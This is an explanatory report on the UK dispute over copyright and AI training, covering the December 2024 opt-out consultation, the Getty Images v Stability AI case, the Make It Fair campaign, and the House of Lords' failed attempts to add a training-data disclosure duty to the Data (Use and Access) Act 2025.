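# The UK dispute over copyright and AI training: the 2024 consultation and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

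## What UK copyright law says about training AI

In December 2024 the UK government proposed letting AI developers copy books, pictures, music and journalism to train their models unless the copyright owner had objected in advance. Writers, musicians, publishers and picture agencies campaigned against the plan. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, tried to use an unrelated bill on data to make developers disclose what they had trained on. The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 in June 2025 without that duty. It left the copyright rules on training unchanged but included a promise of reports. In the main report, *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK government dropped the December 2024 plan as its preferred option and did not choose another.

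The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* contains the UK's copyright rules. A right holder, the person or company that owns the copyright in a work, controls certain uses of it, and copying is the most important of these for AI. For those uses, anyone else needs a licence or an exception, which is a rule that allows a use without the right holder's permission. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts, methods or ideas. AI developers rely heavily on this distinction. Google told the government that its generative models are networks of "learned relationships", not databases of works. But developers still face a problem, because a computer has to copy a work before it can learn from it.

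### From web page to model

Suppose a photographer in Leeds puts a captioned picture on a website. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, finds the picture and records it in a dataset. Some datasets, such as Common Crawl, hold the scraped pages. Others, such as the LAION datasets behind several image generators, hold only captions and links, so developers have to download the picture from the website.

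Downloading a work makes a copy of it. Under section 17 of the 1988 Act, copying means reproducing a work "in any material form", which includes storing it electronically and making copies that are transient or incidental to some other use. Anyone who offers a dataset to the public in the UK may also infringe the separate right, under section 20, to communicate the work to the public. Whether a bare link does so depends on whether it lets people see a picture they could not otherwise have seen.

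Before training, the developer removes duplicates, standardises sizes and often compresses each image with an autoencoder, a neural network that turns pixels into a much shorter list of numbers representing shapes and textures. Lawyers disagree on whether the compressed version is still a copy, which depends on whether the photographer's creative expression survives in it. In the UK government's example of a cartoon mouse, any mouse has ears and a tail, but the particular shape of the ears is the artist's own, so a heavily compressed file that keeps that shape is still a copy. This may hardly matter for the harbour picture, since the developer has already stored the full image.

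The best public account of training in a UK case is in the High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a dispute over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability had downloaded every image in the dataset to Amazon's cloud storage. On each training pass, the machines fetched the images and put temporary copies in the memory of their graphics processors. The software added random noise to a compressed image, had the network predict the noise, and adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the prediction. One picture among billions changes the weights very little. An expert witness pointed out that one dataset used in training took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions fitted into a file of 3.44 gigabytes, which is too small to hold all the pictures.

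The network may memorise the harbour picture if it appears many times in the dataset. The experts in the case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones it was trained on. If the network has memorised the picture, the law on importing and dealing in infringing copies becomes relevant when a company releases the model for download in the UK. When a UK user's prompt returns a substantial part of the photograph, that output is a new copy, and both the user and the provider may be liable for it.

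### Two narrow exceptions

Some developers have cited two exceptions for the copies they make along the way. Neither fits commercial training well.

Section 28A of the 1988 Act allows a temporary copy that is transient or incidental and forms an essential part of a technological process. The copy's sole purpose must be to enable either a transmission through a network or a lawful use of the work, and it must have no independent economic significance. Ministers added the section in 2003 to carry out an EU directive, and the UK Supreme Court considered it in a 2013 case about the copies a computer makes when somebody reads a web page. The copy of a picture in a graphics processor during training somewhat resembles such a temporary copy, but the copy in cloud storage does not, because the developer keeps it and uses it repeatedly. Even for the copy in the processor, the developer would have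 to show that the training was a lawful use, which is the point in dispute. The section also excludes computer programs, so it does not help anyone training a model on other people's code.

Section 29A, which entered UK law in 2014, covers text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or other data to find patterns. A person with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis, but only "for the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose", and must acknowledge the source where practicable. Contracts cannot override this right. *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, the University of Sheffield's guide for its researchers, warns that the exception does not cover any purpose that makes a profit, directly or indirectly.

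A company building a product to sell therefore does not meet the first condition. It also cannot get a university to do the copying for it, because passing the copies on, or using them for anything else, infringes copyright unless the right holder agrees. The section restricts copies but contains no rule about trained models, so it is less clear what happens if researchers train a model in good faith and a company later wants to sell it.

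### Why the place of training matters

On this reading, most commercial training on unlicensed work would infringe copyright if it took place in the UK, but most of it takes place elsewhere. Large AI companies told the UK government that they train their foundation models (large, general-purpose models) outside the UK, usually in the United States. Copyright law is one reason, along with the location of data centres and the price of energy. Copyright is territorial, which means that the law of the country where the copying happens applies. A UK photographer who wants to complain about a copy made in the United States therefore has to do so under American law.

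The rules are a greater burden on smaller British firms. Many of them fine-tune a foreign model (train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) or connect it to a collection of documents that it searches before answering. If they download protected material in the UK to do this, section 17 applies to them in full, and they are less able than a large American company to move the work abroad.

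Other countries have drawn the line elsewhere:

- The EU has one exception for scientific research and another for TDM of any kind, commercial or not. Right holders can opt out of the general one, and for online works they must do so in a form that machines can read. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work.
- The United States has no specific exception. Developers there rely on fair use, a defence that courts decide case by case, looking at the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer took and the effect on the market for it. By March 2026 right holders and others had reportedly brought more than 70 AI copyright cases in American courts, most of them involving fair use, and the question remained unsettled.
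- Japan allows the use of a work where the aim is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, provided this does not unreasonably prejudice the right holder. Official guidance excludes generating material similar to protected works, and also copying datasets that someone sells specifically for analysis.

None of these is a blanket permission. The EU has a written exception, but in November 2026 an adviser to its highest court suggested that Google could still be liable for answers from its Gemini assistant that infringe copyright, as Law360 reported in *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

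### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, the picture agency, asked the High Court in London to decide whether UK law applies to a model trained abroad. Getty alleged that Stability AI, the British company behind Stable Diffusion, had scraped millions of its photographs without consent. The trial ran through June 2025, at the end of Parliament's months-long dispute over disclosure.

By closing submissions, Getty had dropped its main claims. It dropped the claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence of any training in the UK. It also dropped the claim that the model's outputs copied Getty's pictures, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples. Dropping those two claims also ended its claim over database rights. Getty kept a trade mark claim about generated images that carried versions of its watermark, and won a small part of it.

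The copyright claim that survived was for secondary infringement. Under sections 22 and 23 of the 1988 Act, a person infringes copyright by importing or dealing in "an article" that is an "infringing copy", if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. Section 27 extends the term to an article made abroad, if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights of Stable Diffusion were an infringing copy because Stability had made them by copying photographs without permission, and people in the UK had downloaded them.

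The first of Stability's two answers was that an article must be a physical thing. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025, so a model can be an article. She reasoned that although Parliament wrote the 1988 Act in the age of floppy disks, the Act protected copies in "any medium", and authors would lose protection if the law ignored copies stored and traded in the cloud.

Stability won the case with its second answer, that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Getty relied on a 2004 decision about a memory chip that held pirated game data for a fraction of a second, in which the judge had said that an article becomes infringing because of how it is made. But Smith read the decision to mean that the chip was an infringing copy only while it contained the data, and Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained Getty's photographs. Getty's lawyers warned that this would let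 companies infringe copyright abroad and then bring the resulting models into the UK. Smith replied that Parliament cannot have meant the law to cover a model that is not a copy.

The ruling's reach depends largely on the fact that Getty did not claim the model's weights held copies of its pictures, or offer evidence that the model had memorised any of them. Another claimant might do so. In the German case *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court treated song lyrics that a model had output as evidence that the model had memorised them. A similar finding in London could make the same model file an infringing copy under Smith's test. Memorisation is hard to prove, however. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Getty complained that even well-resourced companies struggle to protect their work without transparency requirements, and it called on the government to act.

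In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a short High Court ruling of 16 December, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement, a point on which she said "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Getty argues that an infringing copy need not be an actual copy, according to Tobitt's (2025) summary for the trade paper Press Gazette. Smith refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. She also had it recorded in the order that Getty had abandoned its claims about training and outputs, which the appeal cannot revive, so that nobody could later say a court had decided them.

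The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, when Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing. No judgment had been reported by early December. A win for Getty would be a large change because it would expose developers to liability for bringing models into the UK after training them on unlicensed work elsewhere. It might not cover developers who keep a model on an American server and let British users access it over the internet. Getty's case concerns weights that people download, and a hosted model would raise the further question of whether anyone had imported anything.

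### The reforms that failed before 2024

In June 2022, well before the Getty trial, the Conservative government announced a planned copyright exception for text and data mining for any purpose, including commercial use. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception* (2022) described it as the more interesting outcome of a consultation that otherwise changed little. Right holders could not have opted out. They could still have charged for access to their works, for instance through a subscription, but not for a separate licence to mine them.

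The argument for the plan was that it would help the UK compete with other countries. The law firm Bristows wrote in *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023) that it was fair to say the UK was at a disadvantage in text and data mining. Music companies and publishers objected that the exception would give away a use that they could license. Their objections succeeded, and on 1 February 2023 George Freeman, then the science minister, told MPs that the government would not proceed with the exception.

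In March 2023 the government turned to a voluntary approach, asking the Intellectual Property Office, the agency responsible for copyright, to broker a code of practice between AI companies and right holders by that summer. Developers that signed up could expect right holders to offer them a reasonable licence, and ministers said they might legislate if the talks failed. In February 2024 the government announced that the working group would not be able to agree on an effective code, and it did not legislate before losing the general election that July. In December 2024 the new Labour government revived the idea of a broad exception, this time with an opt-out.

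## The proposed exception with an opt-out, and the campaign against it

The Labour government's consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. In the consultation paper, the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024), ministers wrote that the status quo "cannot continue" and set out three aims: control, access and transparency. They wanted right holders to be able to control AI models' use of their work and seek payment for it. They wanted developers to be able to train easily and lawfully on large volumes of online material. They also wanted the law to be clearer, and developers to be more open about what they train on and what their models produce.

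Ministers compared four options against these aims:

| Option | The rule on training | The government's view in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The law stays as it is. | Right holders still struggle to enforce their rights, and small developers face the most legal risk. |
| 1 | Developers need a licence in all cases, and cannot avoid this by training abroad and offering the model in the UK. | Right holders gain control, but the UK becomes less competitive and may lose access to some of the most capable models. |
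| 2 | Developers may mine works for any purpose, with few or no restrictions. | Investment in AI rises, but right holders lose control and payment, and the exception may conflict with international treaties. |
| 3 | Developers may mine works unless the right holder has opted out, and must be more transparent. | This option could meet all three aims. |

They preferred option 3, which they called "the primary object of this consultation".

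### How the opt-out would have worked

The exception would have covered TDM for any purpose, including commercial training, much like the EU's general exception. A developer could have copied the Leeds photographer's harbour picture for training if it had lawful access to it, such as on the open web or through a subscription to a library, which could have set its prices to reflect this use. But if the photographer had reserved the rights in machine-readable form, the developer would have needed a licence. The exception would have applied only to copies made for analysis, so anyone who published the photograph, or ran a model that reproduced it for users, would still have needed permission.

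Crawlers visit too many pages for anyone to read the terms on each, so software must be able to detect the reservation. The Intellectual Property Office described three existing methods. A website can use a robots.txt file to keep crawlers away, and over half of news publishers already did this to block the main AI crawlers. A creator can also attach metadata to the work itself, or enter the work in a registry such as Spawning's "Do Not Train" list. The office acknowledged that none of these methods was good enough yet. Robots.txt, the most common, blocks crawlers from a site but does not recognise reservations on individual works, and a right holder cannot use it to allow search indexing while refusing generative AI.

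For this reason ministers said they would not introduce the exception without transparency measures and an easy way for right holders to opt out. Developers would have to disclose more about which works they used and how they got them, but the paper left open how much detail they would have to give and whether this would require legislation.

Four weeks into the consultation, on 13 January 2025, ministers published the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), an independent report led by the tech entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Recommendation 24 was to reform the UK's TDM rules to be "at least as competitive as the EU". The plan praised the EU's approach for supporting innovation while letting right holders keep control, and warned that the UK was falling behind. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), ministers agreed with 47 of the plan's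 50 recommendations and partly agreed with two more. On recommendation 24, they said only that they had launched a consultation. But the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had endorsed the plan as a whole, so right holders had some reason to wonder whether ministers had already decided.

### Testing the government's case

The argument for option 3 ran roughly as follows. UK law on training is unclear, so developers train abroad, where UK copyright does not apply. A clear exception would bring some of that training to the UK. Right holders would keep control through the opt-out, and developers would buy licences from those who opted out.

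Right holders denied that the law was unclear. The Association of Online Publishers, in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), carried a statement from the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, an alliance of publishers, music companies, picture agencies and creators' groups. The coalition said UK law clearly requires a licence for commercial TDM, and that the only uncertainty was about who had used British work without permission and how they had obtained it. The 1988 Act supports the coalition on the main point, since its TDM exception covers only non-commercial research. There was real doubt about models trained abroad, because the High Court had not yet heard the Getty case. The proposed exception would not have resolved that doubt, since by the UK government's own later account it would have left the rules on importing infringing copies unchanged. The Society of Authors complained that the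 consultation was itself creating uncertainty that hurt the market for licences.

It is also doubtful that a lack of clarity sent developers abroad. The Intellectual Property Office wrote that they train in countries with "clearer or more permissive rules", which combines two explanations. American law is hardly clear, with dozens of fair use cases pending, yet developers train there. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told the consultation that it could invest in the United States because American law has exceptions, including fair use, that protect AI development. This suggests that developers mainly want permission. If Parliament had made the law clear by adopting option 1, they would have had even less reason to train in the UK.

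In its March 2026 report, the UK government concluded that an exception might not be the deciding factor in where many firms train their models. Developers already based abroad would have little reason to move, since copyright was only one of their reasons for training there, and much would depend on the outcome of the American cases. A company that thought American law more generous would also have little reason to leave the United States if the UK copied the EU's rules. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, predicted that developers would go on training on British work whether or not its owners had opted out, and that the UK would miss the economic benefit. The group was arguing for option 2, but its prediction also undermines the idea that an opt-out would protect anyone's work from being used for training abroad.

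Small British firms that fine-tune models in the UK were more likely to benefit, because an exception would have reduced their legal risk. The benefit would have been limited, however, because fine-tuning often requires specialist data that is not on the open web, and firms would still have had to pay to access it.

Whether right holders would keep control, the last step in the argument, depends on whether option 3 is compared with existing law or with what they could enforce in practice. A photographer who does nothing keeps the right under existing law to refuse commercial mining in the UK but would lose it under option 3, so the opt-out gave right holders no new legal power. Ministers argued more persuasively that a reservation developers could recognise, backed by disclosure, would be worth more than a right few people could enforce. A news publisher, for example, could reserve its whole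 output and then negotiate licences, while developers used other, usually less valuable, material for free. The Intellectual Property Office admitted, however, that it was unclear how far the EU's version had led to more licensing.

### Two scenarios

The effect of option 3 would have depended on how many right holders opted out, which nobody could predict. The UK government described two possibilities in its March 2026 report.

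If most rights holders opted out, the exception would not give developers the billions of works needed to train a large model. They would still need licences, especially for the most valuable material, so the result would not be very different from existing law. Large companies could fill the gap from other sources more easily than start-ups could. Several AI companies opposed option 3 because they expected this outcome.

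If few right holders opted out, because doing so was difficult or because copies of their work sat on too many websites, developers could gather large datasets without paying, much as under option 2. Right holders who wanted to sell licences would be "competing with free", and would also face competition from the output of models trained on their work. Many creative organisations expected this outcome. Sony Music Entertainment argued that without a working opt-out, options 2 and 3 are the same.

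The government did not say which was more likely. A mixture seems plausible, since large publishers already block crawlers and have staff to negotiate licences, while an individual illustrator may never hear about the opt-out. In that case, the exception would have given developers mostly the work of the people least able to object.

### Objections to the opt-out

Individual creators and their representatives complained mainly about the burden of opting out. According to the UK government, many individuals sent in a template response saying that the plan would "disproportionately harm small creators, who are the least likely to reserve their rights". The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group, called opting out "significantly burdensome" for individuals and "impossible" for large volumes of work. Google replied that technical solutions such as robots.txt already existed. That is a fair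 answer for a newspaper with its own website, but less so for an illustrator who posts on somebody else's platform and cannot edit its robots.txt file. Ministers gave a stronger reply, saying they would wait until simple tools were available, but this in effect conceded that the objection was sound for the time being.

Reserving rights is harder when copies of a work appear elsewhere. The photographer in Leeds may reserve the rights on the website where the harbour picture first appeared, but a tourist board may have licensed it and a blogger may have taken it without asking. The Intellectual Property Office raised this difficulty and suggested that a reservation might have to apply to the work wherever it appears, so that developers would have to try to avoid every copy. Right holders agreed. The Alliance for IP, which represents rights-owning industries, wanted reservations to apply "irrespective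 of when, where and how" someone might copy a work.

This was the worst version of the plan for developers. OpenAI feared that it would have to review its data for new reservations before each training run, in "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". Developers preferred a signal that a crawler can read where and when it collects the data. Alina Trapova, who wrote the response from University College London's Institute of Brand and Innovation Law, pointed to EU debates over the same questions, including whether an opt-out can take effect after mining has happened. It is hard to see a compromise that would have satisfied both groups, because an opt-out broad enough to protect the harbour picture everywhere makes it more likely that developers gain little, while one that is convenient for crawlers makes it more likely that right holders lose control.

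Respondents also asked what would happen if only some of a work's owners opted out. One person may own a song's melody, another its lyrics and a record company the recording. Under the consultation paper's proposal, a valid reservation by any right holder would block the exception for the whole work. This would protect a lyricist who objects, but overrule a composer who is happy for developers to use the song. It also leaves open how a developer would find a reservation that the lyricist has made elsewhere.

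Some opponents would have rejected even a perfect opt-out. UK Music, which represents the music industry, said that under copyright "consent must be obtained, never assumed". Taken literally, this is too strong, because copyright has always had exceptions, such as the one for quotation, that require no consent. A better argument is that these exceptions are narrow. International treaties impose a three-step test, under which an exception must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and must not unreasonably prejudice the right holder's legitimate interests. The British Copyright Council, another alliance of right holders, argued that options 2 and 3 failed all three steps. The EU has had a similar exception for years, which is evidence against this argument but not conclusive. Much depends on whether selling licences for AI training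 is now part of the normal exploitation of a work, and each new licensing deal makes that easier to argue.

### The developers disagreed too

Option 3 was meant as a compromise, and some technology companies accepted it as one. Google supported a modified version, with a separate exception for research. The IP Federation, which represents innovative companies, urged ministers to enact it "without delay", and some members of the trade body techUK called it the minimum needed to stay competitive. RELX, which publishes journals and sells analytical tools, thought it could reconcile the two sides "with the right safeguards".

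Others wanted option 2, the broad exception. OpenAI asked for a straightforward rule before it invested billions of pounds in infrastructure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that a broad exception was consistent with the purpose of copyright and would help improve AI safety, reduce bias and support more advanced models. The Startup Coalition said the other options would widen the gap between start-ups and the largest technology companies. Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for access to knowledge, objected that an opt-out would make people buy a second licence for material they could already read lawfully.

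Some right holders said they would rather follow American fair use than the EU's opt-out, because they expected American courts to interpret fair use narrowly. Many developers also favoured fair use, but because they expected the courts to interpret it broadly.

### Make It Fair and the silent album

The Creative Rights in AI Coalition had prepared for the consultation. It released the Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Principles and Statement* on 16 December 2024, the day before the consultation opened, and called for a market in licences based on respect for copyright. Its first response to the consultation paper, in CEPIC's *AI And Copyright Consultation*, was that right holders did not support the new exception and that developers should have to seek permission. (CEPIC is an association of picture agencies.)

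On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, national and regional daily newspapers printed the same cover, headed "Make It Fair", and put the same message on their websites. Printweek's *'Tech giants should not profit from stolen content'* noted that it was unusual for rival media groups to co-operate like this. Nation.Cymru reported that the News Media Association, the trade body for news publishers, organised the covers, while Pan Macmillan's *The ‘Make it Fair’ campaign* credited the launch to the wider coalition, to which the association belonged. Weekly titles were to run the campaign over the following week and encourage readers to write to their MPs, according to *Make it Fair*, a notice from ALPSP, an association of learned and professional publishers.

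The covers accused the government of wanting to let "big tech platforms" use British creative content "without our permission or payment", but did not mention the opt-out. The organisers' campaign page, the News Media Association's *AI is profiting from human creativity*, was more exact, saying that companies could use the content "unless the creators specifically say 'no'" and that this left creators to police their own work. The page asked the government to enforce existing copyright law and ensure that creators were properly rewarded. It also said that creative talent generates £120 billion a year for the economy, a figure that measures the size of the creative industries but not how much of their income the exception put at risk.

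On the same day, more than 1,000 artists, including Kate Bush, Annie Lennox and Damon Albarn, released a nearly silent protest album, *Is This What We Want?*, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Damon Albarn, Kate Bush among 1,000+ artists to release silent album*. It consists of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces, which represent the effect the artists expected the proposals to have on musicians' livelihoods. The 12 track titles, listed in order in The Needle Drop's *1,000 artists release silent protest album against AI*, spell out "The British Government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". The proceeds went to the charity Help Musicians. Ed Newton-Rex, the composer who had the idea for the album, said in Hot Press' *Kate Bush and Annie Lennox among 1000 UK musicians on silent album* (2025) that the plan would hand musicians' life's work to AI companies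 "for free". This would apply only to musicians who did not opt out, but the campaigners expected that group to be very large.

### What the responses showed

The consultation drew 11,520 responses, of which 10,110 came through Citizen Space, the government's online survey platform, and 1,410 by email. According to the government, 81% preferred option 1, 10% preferred option 0 and only 3% preferred option 3, the government's own choice. Option 2 had even less support. The percentages in the government's December 2025 progress update were different because they covered only online respondents. For the March 2026 report, officials also tried to record the preferences of people who had replied by email.

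The two leading options had a lot in common. Many supporters of option 1 were content with existing copyright law and wanted transparency measures to help them enforce it. Relatively few asked Parliament to narrow the existing exceptions. So the 81% who chose option 1 did not necessarily support every part of it, such as applying UK rules to models trained abroad. The safer conclusion is that 91% chose an option without a new exception.

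These figures do not measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond, and a novelist who feared losing income had more reason to respond than an office worker who uses a chatbot. The government noted that the AI users who replied might not reflect all the sectors that use the technology. Campaigning organisations and individuals also circulated template letters and survey answers, which many people repeated or built on, and officials counted each reply separately. The percentages therefore partly reflect how well the creative industries organised. However, several of the large AI developers also rejected option 3, and the template letters do not account for their opposition. The government had designed the option as a compromise, but few on either side supported it, and in March 2026 the government dropped it as its preferred way forward.

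By then the campaign had long since turned to disclosure. In May 2025, shortly before one of the House of Lords votes, more than 400 artists, creative workers and executives called on the UK to make transparency in AI training mandatory, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. On 13 May supporters of Make It Fair met MPs and peers at a reception in Parliament, which the British Copyright Council's *BCC Make it Fair campaign rally of parliament* described as an effort to secure proper payment from AI firms. Campaigners could pursue disclosure before the government decided on the exception, because MPs and peers could try to amend a data bill already before Parliament.

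## The duty to disclose training material, and the votes in Parliament

When ministers introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in October 2024, it covered digital identity checks, a register of underground pipes and cables, and the reuse of personal data for research, but not copyright. Baroness Kidron, a former film director who sits in the Lords as a crossbencher (a member of no party), used the bill to raise the issue of copyright mainly because it was available.

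Kidron had already proposed a copyright amendment to a bill on digital markets in January 2024, when Labour was in opposition. Labour's Baroness Jones of Whitchurch said then that she hoped that bill would bring "long-overdue copyright protection". By 2025 Jones was the minister asking peers to reject Kidron's amendments, and Kidron reminded her of the remark on 2 June, in a debate that Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) reproduces from Hansard, the official record. Kidron also complained that the consultation had no timeline. Ministers had given no date for a later bill. Lord Brennan, a Labour peer who supported her, compared the data bill to a bus that the government should board instead of waiting years for the next one.

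Ministers said throughout that this was the wrong bill, but the parliamentary clerks had accepted the amendments, and training material is data. The government had also brought copyright into the bill. TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records that on 7 May the data minister, Chris Bryant, had MPs add "works protected by copyright and the development of artificial intelligence systems" to the bill's long title, the formal statement of what it covers. At the time, the government was adding its own duties to report on the subject. So Peter Kyle, the science secretary, was wrong to tell MPs two weeks later that the bill "does not mention AI or copyright".

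The government had a good reason to want the bill passed quickly, which gave Kidron some leverage. Lord Knight, another Labour peer, pointed out in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) that the UK needed it for "EU data adequacy reasons", meaning the EU's permission for personal data to flow freely to Britain.

### The argument for disclosure

Kidron wanted input transparency, which means that AI developers disclose the works they used and how they obtained them. Her argument had four premises:

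1. UK law already forbids copying works for commercial training without a licence.
2. Owners cannot enforce their rights if they cannot see anyone breaching them.
3. Disclosure would push developers to buy licences, and a market would grow.
4. Delay makes the loss permanent, because developers go on taking work in the meantime.

By May ministers largely accepted the first premise. Kyle told MPs on 22 May that existing law was "very certain" but not fit for purpose, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). One MP replied that the foreword to the government's own consultation paper had suggested otherwise. Kyle's better point was that the issue is global. Developers had scraped much of the material abroad, and he said the UK should not imagine it had "extraterritorial reach that we simply do not have". This was a fair objection to part of Kidron's January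 package, which would have made developers follow UK copyright law wherever they trained. It was less convincing against a duty to disclose, which applied to companies serving UK users. A country can set conditions for selling a product there without claiming to govern copying abroad, although it may struggle to enforce them against a company with no office in the country.

On the second premise, Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer and crossbencher, asked how artists could go to court for their royalties if they could not see the infringement. Ministers replied that existing law still protected their work and that several publishers and music labels had signed licences under it. Those licences show that large companies can negotiate, but not that an illustrator can. Bryant more or less admitted this on 14 May, in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, when he contrasted Getty Images,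 which has "deep pockets", with individual artists.

However, disclosure would have solved less than its supporters implied. Getty's case showed that where the training took place also matters, and none of the texts peers proposed expressly required developers to disclose that. A photographer could have learned that a company had used a picture, but not whether UK law applied.

Bryant also accepted much of the third premise, saying that transparency was essential to licensing, and licensing to payment. But he did not want to legislate "piecemeal", and preferred to deal with disclosure together with technical standards, enforcement, access to data and the copyright status of works made by AI. His argument has some merit, because disclosure leads to a licence only if the developer fears losing in court, and for training in the United States that risk depends on fair use.

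The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that the government also did not want to pre-empt its consultation by placing obligations on developers. This argument was weaker because even the government's preferred option included transparency measures, so a duty to disclose was compatible with any likely outcome. The duty could have prejudged only the details, such as whether developers had to identify every work or could publish a summary.

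Those details were hard to work out. On 12 May, Lord Freyberg rejected the claim that disclosure was technically unfeasible, which he said companies such as Google had promoted. Kidron said that creators and AI companies had found many technical solutions at a five-hour meeting she hosted. Bryant answered that other countries, including those in the EU, were struggling to design a proportionate system. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher who had supported the January package, also raised concerns and voted against every later version.

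Kidron opposed delay, arguing that the creative industries consist largely of freelancers who depend on royalties and have no employer to provide sick pay or a pension. She feared that big technology companies would damage these industries as they had damaged the news media. Bryant replied that her amendment would do nothing for months. The Conservative spokesman rightly found this objection odd, since the government's own plan was slower. Jones replied more convincingly that earlier governments had rushed laws through and then had to start again.

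Several Labour MPs asked Kyle to take at least a backstop power to use if voluntary disclosure failed. He refused because his successors might use such a power very differently, and said Parliament should settle the matter in a full bill. He described the amendment then before the Commons as giving him powers he might not use "at all", but under its text ministers "must" make regulations.

Few people in the creative industries still trusted the government. *Baroness Kidron's speech regarding UK AI legislation* (Willison, 2025) quotes her as saying in January that ministers were "hooked on the delusion" that Britain's interests matched those of Silicon Valley. Knight, who did not think the bill harmed creators, said trust had collapsed because the consultation "preferred the wrong option". On 22 May Kyle told MPs he regretted that naming a preferred option had made it look as if he had taken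 a side before everyone felt heard. He said he had thought an opt-out might bring the two sides together, "but I now accept that that is not the case". He promised working groups and legislation, then asked MPs to reject the amendment.

### Five versions of the duty

Peers rewrote the duty four times. The House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* amendment papers contain the January text and the four versions that followed, each known by its amendment number. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of the photographer in Leeds and the picture of the harbour.

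| Text | What it required | Deadline | What the photographer would have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January package | Regulations making developers and crawler operators name their crawlers, list the web addresses visited and identify individual works, with monthly updates | Draft regulations six months after the Act | Which crawler took the picture, from which page, roughly when and for whom |
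| 49B | Regulations making AI companies publish information about their training data, name their crawlers and let owners identify every work of theirs | Draft regulations 12 months after the Act | Whether the company used the picture, and which crawlers it ran |
| 49D | Regulations making AI companies tell owners which of their works they used and how they got them | Draft regulations six months after the government's report on copyright and AI | Whether the company used the picture, and how it got it |
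| 49F | A ministerial statement on the scale of infringement, and a draft bill on disclosure | Three months after the report | Nothing until Parliament passed the bill, then the same as under 49D, plus the name of any third party that supplied the picture |
| 49U | A new section 21A of the 1988 Act, making developers publish a statement of the works they used and how they got them, except for works they had licensed | None given | Whether the picture was on a public list, unless the photographer had licensed it to the developer |

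The January package was by far the toughest. The data protection regulator would have enforced it with large fines, and right holders could have sued for damages if a developer failed to disclose. The law firm HSF Kramer (2025) noted that ministers would also have had to report within 18 months on technical ways to prevent unauthorised scraping.

Kidron gave up some of this with each new amendment. For 49B she used the powers in Part 1 of the bill, which already let ministers make traders publish business data and fine those who did not. In 49D she let ministers decide whether to include any enforcement, and dropped the requirement to name crawlers. In 49F she asked only for a draft of a duty. Its requirement to name third parties would have helped the photographer, since many developers find pictures through someone else's dataset. Berkeley's 49U, the shortest of the five texts, restored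 a direct duty but set no penalty for breaching it.

The Act became law on 19 June 2025 and the government published its report on 18 March 2026. Given those dates, ministers would have had to produce the draft bill under 49F by 18 June 2026, the draft regulations under 49B by about 19 June and those under 49D by 18 September. But when peers voted for 49D, the report was not due until a year after the Act, so they accepted that the draft regulations might not appear until December 2026. Both Houses would then have had to approve any draft regulations, and a draft bill would have needed committee scrutiny before it began its passage through Parliament. The photographer would probably not have learned anything before late 2026 under any of the three versions.

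### The votes in order

| Date in 2025 | House | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Lords | Backed the January package, 145–126 |
| Committee stage | Commons | Removed the package |
| 7 May | Commons | Agreed the new long title without a vote |
| 12 May | Lords | Proposed 49B, 272–125 |
| 14 May | Commons | Rejected 49B |
| 19 May | Lords | Proposed 49D, 289–118 |
| 22 May | Commons | Rejected 49D |
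| 2 June | Lords | Proposed 49F, 242–116 |
| 3 June | Commons | Rejected 49F, 317–185 |
| 4 June | Lords | Insisted on 49F, 221–116 |
| 10 June | Commons | Insisted on rejecting 49F, but offered wider reporting duties |
| 11 June | Lords | Accepted the offer |

The Lords figures come from the official record, UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), and the 3 June result comes from Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025). On 28 January peers formally voted on a minor amendment about the data protection regulator's annual report, but Press Gazette treated the result as a vote for the whole package of amendments in *Lords amendments offer AI copyright protection for publishers* (2025). For 19 May the official record has 289 votes in favour, but the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner and others reported 287 at the time.

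The government's defeats became much heavier in May because the Conservatives changed their position. The number of Conservative peers voting with Kidron rose from 22 in January to 156 on 12 May. Their spokesman in the Commons said the party had found earlier versions of her amendment too prescriptive and had worked with her on one it could support. Some Conservatives also saw a principle at stake. Lord Forsyth told peers that protecting private property was central to a free society. The Liberal Democrats provided between 53 and 60 votes each time, and a large group of crossbenchers joined them. Outside Parliament, the artists and executives who called for mandatory transparency that May also urged the prime minister to back Kidron (Oyama, 2025, *Baroness Kidron’s AI Bill Amendments Pass in Lords*).

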